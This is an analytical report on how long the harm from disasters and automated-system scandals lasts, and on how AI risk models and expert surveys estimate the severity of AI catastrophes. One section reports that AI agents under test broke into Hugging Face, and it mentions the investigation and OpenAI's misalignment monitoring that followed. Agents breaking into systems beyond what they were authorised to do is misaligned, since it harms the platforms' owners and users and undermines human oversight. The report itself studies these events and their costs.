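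A related error can make effects look more persistent than they are. *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think* (2026) examines studies that follow the same people over time to evaluate educational and other programmes. If the group that received a programme had stronger pupils by chance, its scores would be too high both at the end of the programme and years later, and the usual way of combining studies would count some of that chance difference as a lasting effect. Disaster research that follows the same neighbourhoods for years could have the same problem.

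A blackout that everyone forgot within a month rarely gets a 20-year follow-up, so long-run studies tend to overrepresent disasters that caused lasting harm. The bombing studies are an exception, because they became famous for finding a surprising degree of recovery. Suppose researchers study 10 of 100 disasters and find an average ratio of total to immediate harm of 5, while the average for the other 90 is 1.2. The average for all 100 would be about 1.6.

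### Adjusting an estimate for an AI incident

How much to lower an estimate depends on where it came from. A lasting effect estimated by comparing places should start at about half its published size, in line with Kelly's results. For banking crises in industrialised countries, an analyst can use the corrected loss of 4% of output without halving it. Estimates of excess deaths in the months after a hurricane need no such reduction, because they come from comparing a place with its own past.

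Widening the range of a damage estimate matters more than lowering its middle value. In the earlier example, an attack on a region's ports and banks caused $10 billion in immediate damage, and a permanent loss of output brought the total to $77 billion at a 3% discount rate. If the estimate of the permanent loss came from a comparison between places, halving it would reduce the total to about $43 billion. An even chance of the full permanent loss or no lasting loss gives the same average, but with a range from $10 billion to $77 billion. The second version describes the evidence better, since the re-analyses mostly left researchers unable to tell a large effect from none. It also gives governments a reason to plan for the $77 billion case when they decide how much to spend on protection.

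The top of the range should also stay high because some study designs understate lasting harm. Comparisons within a country miss losses that the whole country shares, and a study that stops after ten years can miss effects that appear later. Publication bias and spatial autocorrelation, by contrast, mostly exaggerate lasting harm. An AI incident that hit every region at once, and that people expected to happen again, would lack several of the conditions that helped Japanese cities recover.

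## What failures of AI and automated systems have left behind

When an automated system wrongly marks people as thieves or fraudsters, the first dispute is over whether anything has gone wrong, and it can last for years while the harm grows. In Hiroshima, by contrast, everyone could see the destruction, so people could start rebuilding at once. Three government scandals involving such false accusations are old enough to have an aftermath: Horizon in the UK, Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands.

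Horizon was faulty accounting software, not AI. Post Office branches used it to record transactions, and its bugs sometimes made money appear to be missing. Robodebt, also not AI, spread people's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and treated a mismatch with the fortnightly earnings they had reported as evidence of a debt. The Dutch tax authority's system was the only one of the three that learned from data. It scored benefit claims for risk and used nationality as one of its inputs. All three are still useful comparisons because officials believed a computer's output over the word of the people it concerned, and they could easily do the same with an AI system.

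| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Over 13,300 compensated so far; about 1,000 convicted | Hundreds of thousands | Over 40,000 parents, plus their children |
| Start | 1999 | 2015 | Mid-2000s; risk scores from 2013 |
| Acknowledged | 2019, after a lawsuit | 2019–2020 | 2019–2020 |
| Compensation | More than £1.7 billion | A$112 million paid and A$475 million more approved, besides refunds | At least €30,000 per parent |
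| Political result | Parliament quashed convictions by law | Royal commission; corruption findings against two officials | Government resigned in January 2021 |
| Effect on trust | No clear measurement | Trust has risen since; effect not isolated | Trust fell after 2020; effect not isolated |

### How the harm from Horizon grew

The Post Office began installing the Horizon software in September 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew that the software could show losses that had never happened. Postmasters started complaining almost immediately, but the Post Office insisted that the figures were right until a judge accepted the postmasters' main arguments in 2019.

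The immediate harm from a false shortfall could be small, sometimes tens or hundreds of pounds that a postmaster had to make up. Most of the damage came from what the Post Office did next. It suspended thousands of postmasters and ended many of their contracts, and some went bankrupt. Courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted, and neighbours still shunned many of them. According to their families, 13 people killed themselves because of false shortfalls. The inquiry could not establish the cause of those deaths but considered the link a real possibility.

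A count of Post Office Horizon victims in 2019 would have missed nearly all of them. About 555 people had joined the lawsuit that ended that year. By mid-2025 the compensation schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants, and a year later more than 13,300 people had received money, about 24 times the number in the lawsuit, according to the British government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Fixed offers of £75,000 probably encouraged some people with small losses to claim, so not all the later claimants were hurt as badly as the first.

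The payments averaged about £125,000 per person, but they are a poor measure of the harm. Some people who took a fixed offer received more than they had lost, while the inquiry thought many claims between £20,000 and £60,000 had probably been settled for too little. Compensation also moves a loss from the victims to taxpayers, so adding it to the victims' losses would count the same money twice.

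Delayed repayment is a separate loss. If a postmaster paid £10,000 in 2001 and got it back in 2026 without interest, the refund would be worth less than half the original payment at a 3% discount rate, even before inflation. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, said in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report* (2025) that many people were still in financial difficulty because of Horizon, and that more than 300 people who had claimed in 2020 might still be waiting for a settlement.

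The aftermath of the Post Office's Horizon scandal is still spreading to other cases. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) covers about 100 benefit fraud prosecutions that the Department for Work and Pensions brought with the Post Office's support. Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, reports that an investigation will examine the software that branches used before Horizon. About 87% of claims have been settled, and people can apply until next summer, almost 28 years after Horizon was first installed.

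Horizon may also lead to a better rule on computer evidence, which would be a gain to subtract from its lasting damage. English courts presume that computer evidence is accurate unless someone shows otherwise, which made it harder for postmasters to defend themselves. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, noted that the Ministry of Justice had asked for evidence on this rule. A better rule would protect people whom an AI system wrongly implicates, and there would have been much less pressure for one without Horizon.

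### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Australia's government stopped defending Robodebt after about four years, but by then it had wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed money. Two mothers involved in the lawsuits had sons who died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of this comes from a 2020 settlement, which iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* values at A$1.8 billion. Much of that was refunds and cancelled debts, which returned people to the financial position they should have been in.

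Compensation for the distress itself has come later and is smaller. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), an average of A$3,800 each. Administration and legal fees could reach A$73.5 million, or about 15 cents for every dollar of compensation. Unlike the compensation, these fees are a real loss to society, because lawyers and administrators could have spent the time on something else. Individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), 13 years after the scheme entered the budget.

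The search for someone to hold responsible has damaged another institution, Australia's new anti-corruption commission (the NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate six people whom a royal commission had referred to it. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* describes hundreds of public complaints about that decision, which the NACC's inspector then found to be flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest. The NACC eventually investigated and found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* reports that neither will face criminal charges, for lack of admissible evidence.

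In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often over small mistakes in their paperwork, and told many to repay everything they had received. Some owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their jobs or homes. The national ombudsman warned about the practice in 2017. The government resigned over it in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024.

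It is hard to say how much of the Dutch harm the risk scores caused. They influenced which families officials examined, but people decided to demand full repayment, and those demands would have ruined some families even without any software.

The authorities took into care more than a thousand children whose parents were affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and many people blamed the scandal. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found that, for most, the scandal had not raised the chance of a child protection order. Families in financial trouble were more likely both to attract the tax authority's suspicion and to lose custody. The comparison does not rule out harm to particular families, but it shows that the raw count was a bad estimate of how many children the scandal had put into care.

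### What happened to trust in government

Surveys in Australia suggest that trust can recover from a scandal like Robodebt, or at least that other changes can outweigh the damage. Centrelink, which sent out the debts, was the least trusted federal service in 2022–23, at 63%, according to Government News' *Survey reveals most and least trusted public services*. Two years later, trust in Centrelink, satisfaction with it, or both had risen by more than five points. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025) also reports that trust in public services overall rose four points in a year to 62%, matching its pandemic peak. People whose trust had grown mostly mentioned shorter waits, better digital services and more helpful staff.

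Even the low starting point may have had little to do with Robodebt. Child support and disability insurance were also near the bottom of the 2022–23 ranking, though neither service ran the scheme. People may distrust agencies that decide whether they get money they badly need. The survey began in March 2019, almost four years after Robodebt started, so it has no figure from before the scheme.

A national survey can also miss severe damage to a small group. If Robodebt harmed 400,000 people, they would make up about 2% of Australian adults. Even if all of them stopped trusting the government for life, the national figure would fall by at most two points, and an improvement in phone waiting times could hide that fall. *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust*, by the minister Patrick Gorman, reports that the share of Australians with high or moderately high trust in public institutions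 rose from 38% in 2021 to 51% in 2025. That is good evidence against a large national loss of trust, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the victims.

Dutch trust in parliament fell steeply between 2020 and 2022. The benefits scandal probably contributed, but trust had jumped at the start of the pandemic and was likely to fall again anyway. The scandal's effect on voting seems to have been delayed and brief. Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who had helped to expose it, founded a party that won 20 of the 150 seats in 2023 and lost all of them two years later. Voters had many other reasons for supporting the party and then abandoning it.

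### Do people blame every AI system for one failure?

If people treat all AI systems as alike, one bad failure could drive them away from systems that work well. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news article about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely another person in the same job was to do so.

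On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.3 for the other algorithm and 4.8 for the other person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans and among 202 people with a background in technology. The effect is modest. A randomly chosen reader who had read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader who had read about the person about 60% of the time.

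To test whether the gap arose simply because people expect more mistakes from algorithms, Longoni and colleagues told 502 new participants that between 35% and 40% of such calculations were wrong on average. The gap remained and was slightly larger. Participants also thought that algorithms resembled one another more than human officials did, and this belief statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. Knowing more about AI made no difference. But in another experiment, the gap disappeared when participants read that the algorithms had little in common.

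That suggests a simple remedy, telling people that the systems are unrelated, but doing so would not always be honest. Longoni and colleagues considered government systems unlikely to be similar because different agencies and contractors built them. Many public services could now run on a few models from the same few companies. If a benefits system fails because of a flaw in its underlying model, people have good reason to be wary of another system built on that model, and telling them that the two are unrelated would mislead them.

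It is fairly well established that people generalise from one AI failure, but newer evidence is mixed on whether they always do so more than from a human one. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments with about 700 people each. When one chatbot behaved immorally, people thought worse of chatbots in general, but in the first experiment an immoral human assistant damaged the reputation of human assistants just as much. The effect spread further for AI than for humans only in the second experiment, where the assistant had a name.

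None of this research measures lasting distrust. Participants in the main experiments gave their ratings within minutes of reading the article, and nobody asked them again later, so the effect could fade in a day or last ten years. The experiments by Longoni and colleagues also compared an AI failure with a human failure, without a control group that read about neither, so they can't be used to calculate how much trust an AI failure destroys in total.

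People may also be less angry about a machine's mistake than a person's, even though they generalise from it more. Longoni and colleagues cite studies in which people were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person, and reacted less harshly to a company when an algorithm caused the harm. An AI incident might therefore reduce trust in more systems, but by less in each. If so, a survey about the company at fault would miss part of the damage.

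### Cruise and Waymo

The robotaxi industry provides a test outside the laboratory. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had held back information about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless rides across the country and recalled its 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi service.

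Most of that money can't be counted as damage from one injury. General Motors gave cost and growing competition as its reasons for closing the service, so it might have closed it anyway, though perhaps not as soon. The loss to society was also smaller than the loss to the company, since engineers found other jobs and passengers could use a competitor. As with Horizon, part of the aftermath came from the organisation not telling the whole truth. If Cruise had described the whole event to officials on the first day, it might have kept its permits or lost them for a shorter time.

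The damage does not seem to have spread far beyond Cruise. The motoring organisation AAA found that 68% of American drivers in early 2023 were afraid of riding in a self-driving car. In early 2024, three months after the injury, 66% were. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept expanding and now gives more than half a million rides a week. These facts fit poorly with the experiments on generalisation. People who can try a service themselves, or watch it work in their own streets every day, may soon stop relying on news about another company's service.

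Waymo later faced a strong reaction to an incident in which it said nobody was hurt. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) also reports the company's estimate that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, and one still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

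A safety measure like this can cause harm of its own, as the reactor shutdowns after Fukushima did. If Waymo's estimate also holds on freeways, its cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100, so moving all of those trips back to human drivers would add 82. But the estimate is Waymo's own, it probably reflects mostly city driving, and some passengers will take a slower Waymo route rather than switch to a human driver. The ban might also prevent a car from killing a road crew. It is only a few weeks old, so its net effect is unknown, but that effect will probably be small if the ban ends soon.

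### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The event had no reported casualties, so it would score zero on a scale based on deaths.

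The consequences so far are mostly legal and institutional. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case could take years. Any money OpenAI pays will be a transfer, like the compensation for Horizon, but the legal work and the extra security that other companies buy will be real costs.

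Some of the break-in's effects may be beneficial. In October, OpenAI stated in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of its most capable models. If that prevents a worse incident, the benefit could outweigh all the harm from the break-in. But outside researchers had separately found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that summer, so the company might have made the change without the break-in. Less than five months later, any estimate of the total lasting damage would consist almost entirely of guesses about the lawsuit, new rules and how much less people will trust AI agents.

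### The limits of a short record

Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch scandal show that automated systems can cause harm that lasts for decades. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because, like many well-studied disasters, they are famous for having gone on so long. When an agency corrects a faulty system in its first month, a royal commission rarely follows, and hardly anyone records the case. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries for *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

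The existing databases also favour sudden events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Like MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, its two sources treat an incident as a single event, so they mostly miss harm that builds up slowly. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible outcome. That is reasonable for a catalogue of dangers, but it makes the data unsuitable for measuring how much harm occurred or how long it lasted.

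Even a correct record of payments can leave out the harm that lasts. One news story that Longoni and colleagues adapted for their experiments was about a couple in Michigan whom the state's automated system had wrongly flagged for unemployment fraud. The state fined them $10,000 and seized their tax refunds for three years, and they lost their van and filed for bankruptcy. Michigan later dropped the charges and paid back $6,000. An incident report written then might have described the case as resolved, though a bankruptcy can make it harder for years to borrow money or rent a home.

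Widespread use of generative AI began in late 2022, so the aftermath of its earliest incidents spans about four years. In 2003, when Horizon was about four years old, the Post Office was already prosecuting people based on the software's figures and officially maintained that it worked.

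## Models and expert forecasts of AI catastrophes

Because the record of AI incidents is short, analysts have to estimate how bad a future one could be by building models or asking experts. Most models multiply the chance of an event by a single figure for its harm. That figure could include losses that come years later, but analysts usually count only direct costs or deaths. Researchers who survey experts mostly ask whether an event will pass some threshold, not how long its damage would last.

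### Expected harm from cyberattacks

The usual formula for the yearly harm from one kind of attack is:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If criminals tried to shut down 50 hospital networks a year, succeeded one time in ten and killed 40 patients with each successful attack, the expected harm would be 200 deaths a year. Adding the 160 later deaths per successful attack from the earlier example would raise it to 1,000.

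Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula to convert AI companies' differently worded cyber thresholds into dollars of expected harm per year. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate covers direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations because they are harder to measure. These are probably among the longest-lasting losses, since a firm that restores its computers within a week can still lose sales for years to a rival that has its designs.

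They then estimate how much extra harm an AI model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would cause. In their main calculation, AI increases the number of attacks and often their chance of success, but the harm per successful attack stays fixed. The extra harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public service, and $0.32 billion a year if only vetted customers can. They compare these figures with the $1 billion property threshold in California's law, but only as a rough reference point, because the law applies that threshold to a single incident rather than a year's total.

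The table multiplies their estimates by two possible total-to-immediate ratios, as if the published figures were all immediate harm.

| Who can use the model | Published estimate | With a ratio of 2 | With a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | $67.9 billion | $136 billion | $340 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.64 billion | $1.6 billion |

The extra harm from public access is far above $1 billion in every column. For vetted customers, it exceeds $1 billion at a ratio of about 3, so a company that ignored follow-on harm could wrongly conclude that vetting was enough. This result depends just as much on the baseline cost of cybercrime. If cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year, a ratio of 2 is enough to push the extra harm above $1 billion. If it costs $100 billion, even a ratio of 5 leaves the extra harm at about $0.3 billion.

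A ratio of 5 is plausible for some attacks. After NotPetya, the customers of infected firms lost about four times as much profit as the firms themselves, which gives a ratio of 5 before counting any later years. But applying one ratio to the whole total is crude, because part of the baseline is spending on defence, which has no aftermath. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion also comes from common crimes such as phishing, fraud and basic malware, and most victims of these probably recover fairly soon.

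Attacks on critical infrastructure could have much longer aftermaths, but they contribute less than $10 million of the $67.9 billion because Anterola and colleagues assume that the extra attempts would almost always fail. Even a ratio of 100 would raise their contribution to only about $0.7 billion. In this model, the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid succeeds therefore matters far more than how long the damage lasts. The researchers chose that probability themselves and describe all such inputs as illustrative. They also leave out AI's help to defenders, which would lower the totals.

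Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence for a numerical estimate for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there are no data on how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Anterola and colleagues would measure the harm in casualties, which they consider the natural unit. Even with better evidence, that measure would leave out closed schools and lost output.

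*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) measures severity as economic damage per attack. The researchers modelled nine types of cyberattack and asked nine security experts to estimate the inputs for one of them. They then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to get a distribution of possible totals. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than for probabilities. Damage is therefore one of the least certain inputs, even without counting later losses.

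### Written scenarios priced by insurers

A formula covers only the attacks that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying more by writing detailed stories about AI catastrophes and having insurance underwriters price them. The idea comes from an exercise that American insurers already do for terrorism. In one round, insurers had to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. They estimated their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and the medical bills of workers in the area.

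Under the proposal, one group would write a scenario and a separate group would estimate its probability and cost, so that the people who invent a frightening disaster don't also decide how likely it is. An agency would combine these estimates with losses from real events, publish the result and commission the next scenario.

The simplest version of the mathematics is a *compound Poisson process*, a standard tool in insurance:

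Total loss by time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t. They occur at random, but at a constant average rate. Each Z is the loss from one catastrophe, so the expected loss per year is the average rate multiplied by the average Z. Suppose the earlier attack on a region's ports and banks happens once every 20 years on average. The expected loss is $0.5 billion a year if we count only the immediate $10 billion, and about $3.9 billion a year if we also count a permanent fall in output, which brings the total to $77 billion.

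Underwriters can put the whole $77 billion into Z, but the story and the questions make this unlikely. In another of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist releases a nerve agent on the New York subway, and the story ends after two hours, when the system closes. An underwriter would have to invent everything after that, including whether passengers stay away for a month or for five years. The questions in the Atlanta exercise covered losses within the contaminated area, so underwriters had nowhere to record a fall in output in the rest of the city.

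The simple model also treats catastrophes as independent. A second attack causes the same average loss whether the region has recovered from the first or is still deep in debt, and a disaster never makes the next one less likely by prompting reform. Carpenter and colleagues note that more complicated versions can include some kinds of memory. Their fuller model has a gradual trend alongside the sudden losses, but the procedure deliberately ignores slow changes to concentrate on the jumps. A loss of trust that built up over ten years would therefore count only if an underwriter converted it into a lump sum at the start.

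Carpenter and colleagues accept that underwriters will misjudge the losses, since nobody can observe the true cost of an imaginary disaster. They assume that these errors average out to zero. But if most underwriters leave out the later years, their estimates will be too low on average, and more rounds of the exercise will produce a more precise underestimate. Writing stories that continue for ten years would be an easy way to reduce this problem.

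### Scenarios that add up lost output

In a 2023 scenario, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated that a major cyberattack on a financial payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, averaged across three levels of severity. The total is the difference between expected economic output with and without the attack. It includes business lost far from the original target and part of the recovery, but deaths and lost trust count only if they reduce output.

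The share of a loss that falls within the first five years depends on how quickly the economy recovers. At a 3% discount rate, the first five years contain about 85% of the loss's present value if the yearly loss has a two-year half-life, 28% if the half-life is twenty years, and 14% if the loss is permanent. A five-year total is therefore a good estimate of the full loss if the economy recovers quickly, but it can't be used to predict how quickly the economy will recover.

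*The Loss of Control Playbook* uses an even shorter window for one of its scenarios, in which an AI system causes "decades of economic dislocation". The researchers based the cost on losses from the first three years of the Great Depression, which they acknowledge is probably extremely conservative. If the loss had a twenty-year half-life, the first three years would contain about 18% of it. The estimate may still be useful as a minimum, but it shouldn't be compared with the cost of a scenario that ends after three years.

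Insurers can also prolong the aftermath of a catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent for an AI catastrophe. It estimates that the attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 money, including lost output, and attributes most of this to fear that changed how consumers behaved. Insurers also withdrew cover, which halted major construction projects because banks required insurance that builders could no longer get.

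After an AI catastrophe, insurers might refuse to cover anything involving AI, as they did with terrorism after the September 11 attacks, and firms would then stop using systems that worked well. The paper suggests that a lingering "AI malaise" could follow, and that this kind of pullback would cause most of the economic loss. A government could shorten the pullback by backing insurance, as Congress did for terrorism in November 2002, about 14 months after the attacks.

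### Studies that mostly count lives

Economists who ask how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe tend to measure the harm in deaths. American agencies value the prevention of one death at around $10 million, based on what people will pay, or the extra wages they demand, for small changes in their risk of dying. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, applies this value to human extinction. The basic result is:

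Spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

The formula measures the value of life in years of consumption. Average American consumption is $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years. Jones assumes that the extinction risk is 1% and that spending 1% more would reduce that risk by 0.01% of its size, an effectiveness of 0.01. The formula then gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so spending should be about 1.8% of consumption. Jones considers this a low estimate.

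In the main version of Jones's full model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones assumes that half of the 1% risk is preventable and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that preventable part. The best spending level falls to 8.3% of GDP if a life is valued at $5 million instead of $10 million. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

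These calculations count only the remaining lives of people alive now as a benefit. Giving modest weight to future generations raises the main result from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In both cases, the catastrophe kills everybody or nobody, so it leaves no survivors who are poorer or trust their government less. That assumption makes sense for extinction, but the model can't simply be scaled down to smaller disasters.

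Suppose an AI-assisted attack kills 1% of Americans and permanently lowers output per person by 4%, which is the corrected estimate for banking crises in industrialised countries. At $10 million a life, the deaths cost $100,000 per person, averaged over the whole population. American output is about $85,000 per person a year, so at a 3% discount rate the lost output costs each survivor about $113,000. A model that counted only lives would miss more than half of the damage. If the fall in output instead halved every two years, it would cost only about $9,000 per survivor, and counting lives alone would be a good approximation.

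Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI. They propose a package of safeguards for the United States costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would cut the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%.

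Under their preferred assumptions, which are more generous, the package cuts the risk by 0.5 points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%. The benefits are then more than 20 times the cost. The risk reduction is the most doubtful input and is the authors' own judgement. If the package cut the risk by only 0.05 points, it would fail their most cautious test.

If output per survivor halved permanently, including the survivors' losses would raise the cautious estimate only from $646 billion to $691 billion. Leaving out these losses therefore makes little difference when most of the population dies, but it could make a very large difference when 1% does. The AI incidents that current laws cover, with thresholds of around 50 deaths, are much closer to the 1% case.

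Shulman and Thornley include wider losses in a side calculation about pandemics. They cite an October 2020 estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to lower the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Deaths made up only about $4.4 trillion of the $16 trillion. Most of the rest was lost output over the next decade and lasting damage to physical and mental health. If the calculation counted only deaths, the spending limit would be less than $9 billion a year.

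Cutler and Summers's estimate was also wrong in both directions. It assumed 625,000 deaths, but the United States later confirmed more than 1.2 million, and output recovered faster than most forecasters in 2020 had expected. Analysts who add an aftermath to their models can easily overestimate it, especially if they forecast during a crisis.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a far longer horizon, on the scale of a million years. It estimates the benefit of halving all human-made extinction risks over the next century, measured partly in extra years of human survival. The main version has a discount rate of zero. Even over this horizon, counting years of human survival would miss the harm from a disaster followed by two centuries of poverty, unless the disaster contributed to extinction.

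### What forecasters were asked

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert in the panel's May–June survey gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event happens by then, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack.

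At $10 million a life, the threshold of 50 deaths is equivalent to $0.5 billion, 1/200 of the $100 billion threshold. A signalling fault that killed 60 train passengers would count as a "yes", and so would an attack that killed 60 people and held down a country's output for twenty years. The 62% is therefore a forecast of whether something serious will happen, and multiplying it by any particular amount of harm would be a mistake. As with the legal thresholds, whether an event qualifies can also depend on how long people count its losses.

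LEAP also asked about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid by 2030. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything this large could happen. If they are right, a smaller incident would also make a worse one less likely in the long term, and a forecast of the deaths it causes would miss this benefit.

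Another LEAP question comes closer to measuring lasting institutional damage. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. But the question doesn't cover how long they would stay authoritarian.

The largest of these surveys by number of risks is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025, using the MIT FutureTech severity scale. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts on average gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. With practical and affordable safeguards, their average estimates stayed above 10%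 for five risks and were at least 5% for all 24.

The scale's catastrophic level includes both a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion, but valuing each death at $10 million would put the loss from a million deaths at $10 trillion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever type was easiest to quantify. They also warn against treating the results as real-world frequencies, and against combining them into a probability of at least one catastrophe, since the outcomes are probably correlated.

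The five-year period makes it especially hard to tell how the experts counted lasting harm. If the attack on the region's ports and banks happened in mid-2028, the region would lose about $5 billion of output by late 2030, out of a permanent loss worth $67 billion. One expert might count only the $5 billion, while another might count the full $67 billion because the attack happened within the period. The experts gave one severity rating for each risk and did not rate immediate and later harm separately, so readers can't tell from the ratings which losses they counted.

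The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 15% chance (a quarter of the expert panel's 62%) to any AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone, with a death threshold 20,000 times higher. Different people answered, and the Delphi definition included harms such as a permanent loss of democracy, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the choice of survey could change an expected-harm estimate a great deal, even if the assumptions about the aftermath stayed the same.

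A survey could ask forecasters to estimate an aftermath directly. It could describe an AI-assisted blackout that kills 50 people in its first week, for example, and ask for the excess deaths and lost output after one, five and ten years. The answers would be hard to check, because the event may never happen, and if it does, the last result will come ten years later. Organisers could start with recoveries already under way, such as a region's output after a recent storm or a company's sales after a cyberattack, and learn within a few years which forecasters are accurate.

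## Scoring past disasters on AI severity scales

Scoring past disasters twice, by immediate harm and then by total harm, is a simple way to find out which kinds of event the AI scales misjudge. The average American cyclone has an officially recorded death toll of 24, which is "Substantial" on MIT FutureTech's severity scale, but Young and Hsiang estimate that it kills thousands, which is "Severe". The 1918 influenza is at the top of the scale on any count.

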